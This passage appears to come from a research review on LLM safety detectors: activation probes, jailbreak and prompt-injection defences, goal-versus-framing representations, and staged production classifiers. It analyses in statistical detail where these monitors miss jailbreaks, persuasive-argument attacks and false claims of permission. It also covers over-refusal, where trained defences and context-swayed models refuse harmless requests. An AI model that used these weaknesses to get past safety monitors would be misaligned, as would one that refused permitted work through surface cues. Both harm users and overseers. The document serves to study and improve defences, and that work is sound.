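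Mishra and colleagues excluded two models from the medians for Π because an audit showed that the models' refusal labels were mostly wrong on the requests that mattered. One of the models often began helpful answers with a phrase that the labelling rule counted as a refusal.

### What each position detects

For the last two rows, Mishra and colleagues used 2,248 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. The harmful requests appear in altered language, with a persuasive argument, or inside a jailbreak. Of the harmless requests, 300 are wrapped in the same kind of jailbreak and 236 contain alarming words. Each detector flags as many of the harmless requests as the model itself refuses, as in their test of Llama Guard 3.

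At the end of the instruction, Latent Guard ranked harm worse than a TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts, with all 15 models. The median AUROC was 0.62 for Latent Guard and 0.75 for TF-IDF. TF-IDF had 2,000 training examples of each kind and Latent Guard had 100, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 raised its median only to 0.65. With equal training data, TF-IDF was still better at ranking overall, but at the matched false-alarm rate both detected 24% of the harmful requests, fewer than the 32% that the median model refused.

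Linear probes on the same activations did better, with a median AUROC of 0.809. However, a classifier trained on ordinary sentence embeddings of the same requests reached 0.794 and detected slightly more harm at the matched rate (32.7% versus 31.5%). The model's activations therefore added little to what a general-purpose embedding provides.

Moving Latent Guard to the position just before the reply raised its median detection rate to 44%, compared with a median of 32% for the models themselves. The gain for a typical model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points, and was clearly above zero in 12 of the 15 models.

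Most of that gain seems to come from reading the model's own decision more accurately. Directions designed to capture refusal did about as well, detecting 40% to 45%. Latent Guard caught about 94% of the harmful requests that the model had refused, but only about 18% of those it had supposedly answered. The audit had shown that many of these "answers" gave no harmful help, so the detector was partly finding refusals that the labelling rule had counted as answers. Of 12 flagged replies, about half were hedged or partial, two were plain refusals, and three or four complied outright. The detector does find some harm that the model lets through, but 12 replies are too few to estimate how much.

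Training a linear probe on more examples of harm reduced its gain over refusal, from 8.2 percentage points with 100 examples of each kind to 3.2 with 500. With 2,000, the probe was 2.5 points worse than refusal. If the activations just before the reply held a judgment of harm, more examples should have made the probe better at finding it. The probe's Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12 at the same time, which means it lost its advantage as it moved away from the model's decision.

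The pattern holds across all 38 detectors. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most about 3 points over refusal, and those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained between 4 and 10. No detector had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The detectors share methods and training data, so they aren't 38 independent results. The thresholds are also imprecise, since each is based on only about 24 flagged harmless requests in a typical model.

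Operators therefore face a trade-off, because the position that gives better detection gives a less independent check. On the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 harmful requests with a persuasive argument got an answer from the model without being flagged by Llama Guard 3 or by Latent Guard at either position.

### Does surface form come early and purpose late?

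Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, look at layers instead of positions. They claim that surface form appears in early layers while intent consolidates in later ones. If that were true, a detector could avoid many surface cues by ignoring the early layers.

At every layer, they fitted a direction from harmless to harmful requests, with a covariance correction like the one Schwarz used. They then computed the cosine between that direction and the request's activation at its last position. The list of cosines, one per layer, is the request's trajectory. In random samples from WildGuardMix, the average for harmful prompts rose steadily from about layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless prompts stayed near zero. A detector that uses the shape of the trajectory averaged an F1 score of 84.7 to 89.3 across eight benchmarks, depending on the model.

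The rising curve shows that the two groups become easier to separate in later layers, but it doesn't show which difference between them is responsible. Mohammad and Bayazıt did not match the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic or wording. If the harmful prompts were mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, a representation of topic that grew stronger in later layers would produce the same curve.

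Their harder data don't fill this gap. They report F1 scores of 90.8 to 95.8 on XSTest, which suggests that the finished detector handles alarming words fairly well, but they don't report separate trajectories for those requests. Their test of false alarms uses Alpaca and six other general benchmarks, including school mathematics and programming, where few prompts resemble a harmful request. They also argue formally that harmful trajectories must rise, but the argument assumes that later layers encode harmful intent, so it can't be evidence that they do.

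Some of Mohammad and Bayazıt's results fit the claim poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harm signal first became noticeable at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 14 for direct harmful requests. If purpose emerged late, a request that disguises its purpose should take longer to stand out than one that states it openly. The early signal is more likely to come from the distinctive form of jailbreak prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain the signal's steady rise by saying that jailbreaks reveal their intent gradually. But that happens over the sentences of the prompt, whereas they tracked the signal across layers at a single position after the whole text.

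Mishra and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for the later part of the curve. They found that activations at the last position before the reply start to reflect the model's own refusal about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt use the same position, so their late signal may partly reflect an upcoming refusal. When they removed their direction at the layer where the trajectory rose fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18, Llama's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks fell from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered the rate by at most 6.5 points. This shows that the middle layers matter for refusal, but it doesn't show where purpose becomes visible.

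Matched pairs could test the claim directly. At each layer, one would measure how far the score moves when the action changes but the wording stays similar, and how far it moves when only the wording changes. If the claim is correct, changing the wording should move the score more in early layers, and changing the action should move it more in later ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt report no such comparison, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

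### Separation from refusal and separation from wording

Fairly strong evidence indicates that models, at least open ones of moderate size, represent harm separately from their decision to refuse. Interventions using the inverted question show this separation, and the disagreement statistic shows it across many models. Harm can also still be detected after refusal is removed.

A TF-IDF classifier would pass the last two tests. It gives a request the same score whichever model will answer, so its Π is exactly zero, and it works equally well beside a model that never refuses. A detector that tracks only words can therefore pass both tests. An example from Mishra and colleagues shows how a detector can be independent of refusal and still react to vocabulary. A user asks for synonyms of "happy" and says that he wants to "murder" the word in an essay. Llama 3 answers, but Latent Guard flags the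 request at the end of the instruction. Gemma-3 refuses the same request, and Latent Guard then flags it only at the position just before the reply. The first false flag comes from the word "murder", and the second comes from copying Gemma-3's mistaken refusal.

There is much less evidence that models judge harm separately from a request's wording. Adding a persuasive argument to harmful requests lowered Latent Guard's AUROC on all 15 models, by 0.10 to 0.37. Linear probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind did not have this weakness, and they ranked harm better on these requests than the embedding classifier did. The probes had also learned to discount alarming words, because their harmless training data included many requests that sound alarming. When the threshold was set using only harmless requests that contain such words, the probes' detection rate on harmful requests was about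 47 percentage points higher than the models' refusal rate. But the probes still reacted to jailbreak wrapping. At the same threshold, they flagged 59% of the harmless requests that had it, while the models refused 4%.

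## Training a representation to separate purpose from wording

Detectors trained in the usual ways often depend on wording. A developer may try to prevent this by training a representation with two parts, one for what a request asks for and one for how it is presented.

Separating purpose from wording calls for a factorial design, in which each goal appears in several framings and each framing appears with several goals. Consider a collection of four harmful requests and four harmless ones. If three of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones are framed as fiction, a detector that only flags fiction classifies six of the eight correctly. If two of each are framed as fiction, it classifies four correctly, which is no better than guessing. Training on the balanced collection therefore does not reward a detector for relying on the fictional framing.

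### Pairs that share a goal or a framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but present it as, for example, fiction, professional work or education. The paper uses "goal" to mean roughly what this report calls the expressed request.

Their dataset, GoalFrameBench, starts from existing collections of jailbreaks and harmless requests. GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten versions of each request with the same framing and a new goal, and up to ten with the same goal and a new framing. The researchers also added 983 plain statements of the goals, bringing the total to 6,269 requests. Any two requests with the same goal and different framings form a goal pair (86,824 in total), and any two with the same framing and different goals form a framing pair (89,419 in total).

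The pairs are useful only if their goal labels are accurate, and Farzam and colleagues do not report checking that the rewriting preserved each goal. In one of their published examples, the goal label includes a harmful product that is never requested in the text. In another, a harmless goal, describing how cults have recruited people, becomes a request for step-by-step manipulation techniques. In both examples the framing changed the expressed request, although the design assumes that it doesn't.

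### The training objective

The module that learns from these pairs, ReDAct, is a small network attached to one layer of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. It turns each activation h into a goal vector g and a framing vector f. Training minimises a weighted sum:

$$L=L_{\text{goal}}+L_{\text{framing}}+0.5\,L_{\text{orth}}+L_{\text{recon}}$$

The goal term pulls together the goal vectors of two requests in a goal pair and pushes apart those of requests with different goals:

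$$L_{\text{goal}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(g_i\cdot g_i^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(g_i\cdot g_i^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{j}\exp(g_i\cdot g_j/\tau)}$$

K is the number of pairs in the batch, g_i and g_i⁺ come from the two requests in pair i, and j runs over requests in the batch with other goals. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly differences between dot products affect the loss. If a goal vector has a dot product of 0.9 with its partner, and 0.5 and 0.1 with the vectors of two requests that have other goals, the loss is about 0.02. If the dot product with the partner drops to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.70. Because the partners have different framings, the easiest way to keep this loss low is for goal vectors to leave out the framing. The framing term works the same way on framing vectors and framing pairs.

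The orthogonality term is the average of (g·f)², which penalises goal and framing vectors that point in similar directions. Orthogonal vectors can still contain the same information. If g is (x, 0) and f is (0, x), their dot product is always zero, but both contain x. Farzam and colleagues therefore also use gradient reversal, which trains classifiers to predict framing from g and goal from f while adjusting g and f to make those classifiers fail.

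The reconstruction term is the squared error of a second network that rebuilds h from g and f. This stops ReDAct from discarding information that a detector might need. But it also forces anything in the activation that is neither goal nor framing, such as the language of the request, into one of the two parts.

Farzam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and as τ approaches zero, each part would contain all the information about its own factor. They do not prove that either part would exclude the other factor, which separation requires.

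### How much leaks between the parts

They measure leakage with η², the share of the variation in a vector that a set of labels accounts for. It is 0 if the average vector is the same for every label, and 1 if all requests with the same label have identical vectors. The table gives their results for five of the eight models. The results for the other three resemble those for Llama 2.

| Model | Goal part, explained by goal | Goal part, explained by framing | Framing part, explained by framing | Framing part, explained by goal |
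|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The goal part is fairly selective on most models. The framing part is much less so, and on Mistral the goal explains slightly more of it than the framing does. (Another table in the same paper gives Mistral's framing part as 0.23 for framing and 0.19 for goal.)

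These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what η² random labels would produce. With k labels assigned at random to n requests, η² averages (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is far from zero when there are many labels. If the 983 plain statements are all different goals and η² was measured on the whole dataset, random goal labels would give about 0.16. Much of the apparent leakage could then be chance, but so could a good part of the 0.26 to 0.44 for goals in the goal part. Shuffling the labels and recalculating η² would show how much is chance, but Farzam and colleagues report no such test.

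They also argue that some leakage is desirable, because not every goal fits every framing and a detector may need information about how the two interact.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the framing

The detector built on ReDAct, FrameShield, uses only the framing part. It takes the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless requests, rescales them so that every direction varies equally, and keeps the directions that originally accounted for 80% of the variation. The score of a new request is the squared length of whatever lies outside those directions:

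$$s(x)=\|z-PP^{\top}z\|^2$$

Here z is the rescaled framing vector and P contains the directions kept. The threshold is meant to flag about 5% of harmless requests. FrameShield-Last uses the model's last layer. FrameShield-Crit uses whichever layer in the second half of the model best separates 125 harmful from 125 harmless examples.

The main comparison is with JBShield, an earlier detector that checks a model's activations for toxic content and jailbreak patterns. The table shows accuracy on GoalFrameBench. For the last column, the harmless reference requests came from different goal categories than the test requests.

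| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit | FrameShield-Crit, new goal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
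| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

FrameShield-Crit beat JBShield on every model, though only narrowly on Llama 3. Farzam and colleagues describe the accuracy gap on new goals as relatively small in most cases, but the highest accuracy in the table fell from 0.94 to 0.65. The only exclusion they describe is from the reference set, so ReDAct may have been trained on those goals.

The results don't include false-alarm rates, but these can sometimes be estimated from accuracy and F1 together. On Llama 2, FrameShield-Last had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. If about half the test requests were harmful, as the other results suggest, it must have flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones rather than 5%.

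A second comparison, on the original jailbreaks, includes Llama Guard and other baselines, but the accuracies don't seem to be comparable across detectors. In a test with only harmful requests, an accuracy of a gives an F1 score of 2a/(1 + a). In the Llama 3 comparison, Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.60 and F1 of 0.75 match this formula. FrameShield-Last's accuracy of 0.96 and F1 of 0.86 are possible only if fewer than a fifth of the requests were harmful, and JBShield's accuracy of 0.77 and F1 of 0.86 only if around two thirds or more were. Unless the researchers calculated F1 differently for different detectors, the tests had different mixtures of requests. FrameShield-Last had a lower F1 than JBShield on six of the eight models.

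FrameShield would track what a request looks like even if the framing part of its representation contained nothing about the goal. A harmful and a harmless request in the same fictional framing would then get the same score, and a harmful request in plain words would look ordinary. The detector works only because jailbreaks and harmless requests tend to have different framings, or because the framing part still contains some information about the goal. To test whether a detector can track purpose, one could train a harm classifier on the goal part and try it on new framings. Farzam and colleagues have the data for this experiment but do not report running it.

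### Labelling harm and framing together

*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) used the same two factors without trying to separate them. The researchers trained a six-layer network on the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B to sort requests into four classes, according to whether they were harmful or harmless and whether their framing was direct or adversarial. The data came from WildJailbreak, a machine-written collection with over 50,000 requests in each class. The network classified 94.06% of the test set correctly.

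| True class | Requests | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmless | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Direct, harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Adversarial, harmless | 210 | 55 | 155 |
| Adversarial, harmful | 2,000 | 1,837 | 163 |

The classifier made no mistakes on direct requests, which raises the overall figure a good deal. It missed 8% of the harmful adversarial requests and flagged 26% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on adversarial requests was 90.1%, slightly less than the 90.5% it would have got by calling them all harmful.

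The training and test requests also come from the same source. Fomin's probes had the same advantage in cross-validation but lost it when he left out whole datasets. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on WildJailbreak alone. They tested the classifier's refusals on HarmBench too, but HarmBench has no harmless requests, so this test could not measure false alarms. Length also made the framing easier to recognise, because the median adversarial request in the training data is about ten times as long as the median direct one.

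The network could also get all four classes right without representing harm and framing separately. It could learn one set of cues for harmful requests in plain words and an unrelated set for harmful requests in adversarial framing. Neither set would necessarily help it recognise harm in a third kind of framing.

### What a claim of separation has to pass

The most basic check is to train four probes, which predict the goal and the framing from each of the two parts of the representation. The probes should predict each factor accurately from its own part and no better than chance from the other. At least some of the probes should be nonlinear, because a part can contain information that a linear probe misses.

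A control task shows how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. It uses the same requests and probe but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For example, a researcher could toss a coin to label each goal red or blue, keep that label in every framing, then train the probe on some framings and test it on others. If the probe predicts colour as accurately as harm, it may have memorised which goals were harmful, and the activations need not represent harm at all. The gap between the two accuracies is therefore more informative than the accuracy on harm alone. Memorisation is a real risk because activations have many components. Saglam and colleagues excluded two subject areas from another experiment because those areas had fewer texts than some models' activations have components, which lets a linear classifier separate the groups trivially. Testing on goals absent from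 the training data also guards against memorisation, since no probe can predict a new coin toss.

Concept erasure removes one factor, such as a request's framing, from a representation to test whether another, such as harm, can still be detected. For a factor with two values, the simplest linear method removes the component along the line between the two groups' averages. The averages then coincide, and an ordinary linear classifier predicts the factor no better with the vector than without it, although a nonlinear one may still recover it. If the representation encodes framing and harm separately, erasing the framing should leave harm detection unchanged.

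Erasure is a fair test only on balanced data. Suppose each of the eight requests from the earlier example has a vector with two components, one for a harmful goal and one for fiction. In the unbalanced collection, the fictional requests average (0.75, 1) and the plain ones (0.25, 0). The difference is (0.5, 1), so erasing that direction to remove the framing also removes part of the goal. In the balanced collection, the difference is (0, 1), and erasing it leaves the goal intact. The same problem may explain why detection got worse when Fomin erased the source of each sample.

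The last check is to test combinations of goal and framing that training left out. For example, the training data might include fraud and malware as goals, and fiction and education as framings, but no requests for malware framed as fiction. If the representation separates goal from framing, it should still do so on the new combination. A stricter version tests a type of framing that was absent from training, which is closer to what an operator faces. Farzam and colleagues tested new categories of goal but report no test on new types of framing.

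### Defences that learned new surface cues

Training on contrasting examples can also teach a model to go by wording instead of purpose. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, studied defences that train AI agents to ignore instructions hidden in emails, files and other outside data. These include StruQ, which marks off trusted instructions from outside data, and SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe responses to ones that carry out an attack. On Llama 3, models with these defences missed 73% to 86% of attacks that used an innocent pretext or encoded text instead of the usual trigger words. On Llama 3 and Mistral, they refused 25% to 71% of harmless technical texts containing words such as "override".

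Li and Zhao chose the 350 test samples to expose failures, so these error rates don't apply generally. They included 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not, so part of the decline comes from how the samples were selected. They also report StruQ's overall miss rate on Llama 3 as 62.6%, which is lower than its rate in any of the three categories that make up the total, so one figure must be wrong.

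StruQ on Llama 3 refused 21 of 30 harmless general texts containing trigger words, and 22 of 31 harmless texts that contained trigger words and were about security. SecAlign refused only 1 of the 30 general texts but 14 of the 31 about security. According to Li and Zhao, SecAlign's training data labelled some harmless security documentation as safe to reduce such mistakes, but the model still learned to react to trigger words in texts about security. That rule is more complicated than matching keywords, but it still depends on what a text looks like.

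SecAlign and StruQ also made agents worse at harmless tasks. The undefended models produced a valid first action at least 96.9% of the time, and the defended ones between 22.7% and 53.6% of the time. The models hadn't yet seen any outside material, so trigger words in it can't explain the drop. StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands, which suggests that training had damaged the model's ability to use the correct format. A later version, Meta SecAlign, produced a valid first action 94.8% of the time, so the damage isn't inevitable.

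Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to shortcuts in the training data, but they did not retrain a defence on different data to confirm it.

### Changing the harmless examples

Xue and colleagues did make that kind of comparison. They trained models to refuse the same harmful requests and varied only the harmless examples. These were either about 22,000 Alpaca instructions or 248 refusal triggers, which are the harmless parts left after removing the harmful content from the harmful training requests. The JailbreakBench results are the most relevant because its harmless requests match the format of its harmful ones.

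| Model and training | Harmless examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | none | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | Alpaca | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | Triggers | 97% | 56% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Triggers | 95% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5, before | none | 22% | 6% |
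| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | Alpaca | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | Triggers | 99% | 75% |

Fine-tuning with Alpaca taught the models to refuse nearly everything in both sets. With triggers and reinforcement learning, Llama 3 refused 95% of the harmful requests and 18% of the harmless ones, which is good evidence that it had learned something about the difference. Fine-tuning on triggers helped much less, and every version of Llama 3 trained on triggers still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard harmless requests. Adding triggers also raised the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the fine-tuned Llama 3 did not refuse, from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so all these rates are approximate.

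The harmless training examples had to be very close to the harmful ones. The fine-tuned Llama 3 refused 21% of the ordinary requests in Koala after training on the triggers. It refused 55% after training on versions of the triggers that could drop one person, thing or action, and 60% after training on versions that could drop any number of these. Training on Alpaca had led to 57%, so a fairly small loss of similarity removed almost the whole benefit.

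### Why some contrasts leave a shortcut

Harmless lookalikes don't always help, as Karne found when OR-Bench taught a guard that indirect wording was safe. A simplified version of that case has two surface features, alarming words and indirect wording:

| Training examples | Alarming words | Indirect wording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmful | yes | no | harmful |
| Original harmless | no | no | harmless |
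| Added lookalikes | yes | yes | harmless |
| Missing harmful | yes | yes | harmful |
| Missing harmless | yes | no | harmless |

With only the first two rows, a model can rely on alarming words. The lookalikes in the third row break that rule, but the model can still fit all three rows by treating alarming words as harmful unless the wording is indirect. Adding the last two rows breaks this rule too, because both labels now occur with each kind of alarming request. To label those requests correctly, the model has to use something else, which could be the action.

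Nobody can fill in such a table for every feature. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and a developer won't think of every feature that matters. Making a harmless example from a harmful request avoids much of this work, because the two share most of their features without anyone listing them. This is probably why the triggers worked better than Alpaca. But the wording that changes the action has to differ between the two, and a model can learn that wording instead of the action, as the word-count classifiers did on Schwarz's pairs.

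## What wording cannot reveal, and what context adds

Matched pairs and contrasting examples can help a detector only if the harmful and legitimate requests differ in wording. But people with opposite purposes sometimes send the same text, and a detector that receives only that text cannot tell their requests apart, however well its developer trained it.

### One text from a thousand senders

Suppose 1,000 people ask, in identical words, how a certain malicious program spreads. 970 want to protect their computers, and 30 want to release a modified copy. The detector computes the same vector and score for all of them. If the score is above the threshold, the system wrongly blocks 970 people, and if it is below, the assistant helps 30 people do harm. A better representation of the text would change everyone's score by the same amount, so it can't separate the two groups. Every comparison between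 a harmful and a harmless sender is a tie, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.5.

Blocking at random doesn't help either. If the system blocks a share p of the requests, it refuses 970p harmless people and helps 30(1 − p) harmful ones, so changing p only trades one error for the other. A perfect text-only detector could report at most that 3% of the people who send this text mean harm. The operator then has to weigh the two errors, and blocking does less damage overall only if helping one harmful sender is more than about 32 times (970 divided by 30) as bad as refusing one harmless sender. That is easily true of a request that could lead to an epidemic, and probably false of one that could lead to a stolen streaming password.

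Schwarz proposes that the right verdict H depends on a request's text T, the sender's intent I and the context C, or H = h(T, I, C). These senders share the same text but differ in intent and perhaps in context, so the right verdict differs too. Schwarz does not assume that the three inputs simply add up, and they probably don't. Permission to test a company's network makes a request legitimate if the sender means to report the flaws, but not if he means to sell them. Schwarz also cites an older parallel in computer security, a monitor of privileged programs that could miss somebody misusing login credentials.

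The argument assumes that the texts are identical, that the detector receives nothing else, and that the assistant must either answer in full or refuse. Each assumption sometimes fails. Many senders explain what they want the answer for, which gives the detector different texts to score. An operator may know who the sender is. Some answers are safe to give to everyone. Instructions for recognising and removing the malicious program would help most of the 970 and be of little use to the 30.

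### When the request states its purpose

Two recent studies tested how whole models respond when either the stated purpose or the surrounding conversation changes. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varied the purpose, using a benchmark of 805 prompts in 115 sets, each built around one task. Each set contains a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that could serve either purpose, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version.

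OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, partly from topics in an existing collection of unsafe requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions in each set shared a task and level of detail, and that each version had its intended purpose. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets. They agreed that all the versions in each set were about the same topic, and judged 97.8% of the dual-use prompts to be ambiguous.

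Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers of 20 models for harm and helpfulness. Uppaal and colleagues define an answer's utility as zero if it is unsafe and otherwise as its helpfulness, scaled from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, 0.56, and the average over all models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these averages because models can often do little to help with them safely. The average on dual-use prompts alone was 0.48. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a prompt safely, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less useful, so most of the loss came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution.

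Another of their measures, Triplet Safety, is the share of sets in which a model answers all three versions safely. Uppaal and colleagues treat it as a sign that a model responds consistently to changes of intent, but a model that ignores intent can also score well. Suppose two models each give three unsafe answers across three sets. The first gives all three in the same set and scores 2/3, while the second gives one in each set and scores 0. A model that ignored the stated purpose and reacted only to the task would tend to group its unsafe answers as the first model does. A model that refused everything would score 1. The measure is informative only alongside a check that the model still helps with the benign version.

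The results for dual-use prompts bear directly on whether an assistant can find an answer that is safe for every sender.

| Answer to a dual-use prompt | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General information on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Refusals made up the remaining 2% or so. Leaving out the practical steps evidently did not make an answer safe. According to Uppaal and colleagues, a general answer can still explain mechanisms and weak points that a wrongdoer could use. Changing the task worked much better, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Anyone who classifies an answer as help with a "safer task" has already judged it to be partly safe, and the models may have chosen general answers for the more dangerous prompts. A fairer test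 would have the same model answer the same prompts in both ways.

Wording still mattered when the purpose stayed ambiguous. On average, the five wordings of a dual-use prompt all received safe answers in 53% of sets, all unsafe answers in 21%, and a mix in 25%. Most of the models ran at their default temperature, at which answers vary from run to run, so chance may explain some of the mixed sets.

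Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the dual-use prompts that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer was appropriate. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, which means they hadn't recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given unsafe details in response to the same prompts. This fits the evidence that judging a request and deciding how to respond are partly separate inside a model.

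The exact percentages deserve some caution. On dual-use prompts, the grader's harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while people differed from each other by 0.56. The grader's ratings nearly always differed in the same direction, apparently towards less harm. GPT-5.4 came first on a test it had written, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second, graded itself.

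### When only the conversation changes

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, kept the request fixed and changed what came before it. They chose 300 candidate questions from a public forum on computer security. Three security experts reviewed every candidate, and the researchers kept only the 150 on which all three agreed, of which 50 were benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. They recorded whether each of eight models gave full help, gave limited help or refused, or whether the provider's filter blocked the request.

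In the main test, the models received the 50 ambiguous requests either alone or after an invented conversation in which the assistant seemed to have already refused or agreed to the same request. The models helped in full 75.3% of the time when the request came alone, 57.8% after an apparent refusal and 81.0% after an apparent agreement.

These changes had little to do with the merits of the request, since the invented conversations contained no new facts about the sender's purpose or permission. A user who keeps asking after a refusal is arguably slightly more suspicious, which might excuse some of the drop. The effect of agreement is harder to defend, because agreeing to help with a password reset is no evidence about the next, unrelated request. Yet in a smaller test with 20 requests, the models helped in full 41.9% of the time after apparent refusals and 67.5% of the time after a conversation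 in which the assistant had agreed to help with a password reset.

The drop in help after refusals is the firmer result. Yang and colleagues repeated the test three times with 20 requests and five models. The models again helped less often after refusals (74.3%, compared with 93.0% for the request alone), but they did not help more often after agreement (90.0%). Refusals barely affected clearly benign requests, which still received full help in 397 of 400 cases.

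Another test used 75 requests and a longer conversation that worked through the task in stages. Full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2%.

| Requests | Full help, request alone | Full help, after the longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Ambiguous | 72.0% | 49.5% |
| High-risk | 51.0% | 32.0% |

The models became more cautious mainly about ambiguous and high-risk requests, so the conversation may have made the purpose or the danger clearer. New refusals also mentioned the earlier conversation much more often than answers that still gave full help. But the conversation ended by asking for another version of a working demonstration instead of repeating the original question, and some of the extra caution may be a response to that difference. Three models accounted for the whole net decline in help, while two OpenAI models helped more often, partly because OpenAI's filters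 blocked 29 of the requests sent alone but none in the longer conversations.

### A stated purpose may be false

Yang and colleagues treated a phrase such as "my server" as a claim of permission, not proof of it. In one of their examples, the sender said he was testing his own website, but the experts still classed the request as high-risk because of what he wanted to be able to do.

Anyone can type a false claim, which limits what a detector can learn from one. Suppose that 582 of the 970 harmless senders in the earlier example mention authorised work, and only 3 of the 30 harmful ones do. About 0.5% of the 585 people who make the claim mean harm, compared with 3% of all senders, so the claim is good evidence that a sender is harmless. Now suppose that the assistant starts answering everyone who makes the claim, and all 30 harmful senders find out and make it too. Of the 612 people who now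 make the claim, 30 (4.9%) mean harm, so it has become weak evidence against the person who makes it.

A longer history is harder to fake than a sentence, though not impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on discussions of self-harm and violence in which usually no single message revealed the danger. It reports that Astra, its leading public model, did considerably better than its predecessor on these tests, which OpenAI's staff chose and graded.

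### A broad filter and a slower check

The main developers now screen dangerous subjects in stages. A fast classifier checks all traffic and sends anything doubtful to a slower model, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage then adds some computation and a short delay, but the user still gets an answer if the second stage finds nothing wrong.

In Astra's case, the first stage is designed to track topic, and it only identifies conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. That would be a serious fault in a detector that blocked requests by itself, but it is acceptable in a filter that only selects them for review. The second stage is a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety. It compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks any answer that falls into a high-risk category. For some higher-risk uses, a classifier on Astra's activations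 can also pause an answer partway through until a separate check has finished.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early form sent about 10% of traffic to its second stage. The final form uses a linear probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate language model for the second. It uses less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run Anthropic's earlier single classifier on all traffic. The classifiers judge each answer together with the request, because an answer in coded language can look innocent without the question.

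Google's design differs in one important respect. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the probe has two thresholds. It passes every request that scores below the lower one, flags every request above the upper one, and asks a language model only about those in between:

$$\text{verdict}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s(x)\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \tau_1<s(x)<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s(x)\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

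The combination sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. But a legitimate request with a very high score never reaches the language model, and Schwarz's matched pairs show that some probes give such scores to nearly all legitimate requests on dangerous subjects. Google's probes are less prone to this because their training data include legitimate security requests. Google has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini, but its developers say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

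A slower check can track the stated request more closely than a probe can, and it may detect a harmful detail in the answer, but it still relies only on the conversation.

### What the published false-alarm rates cover

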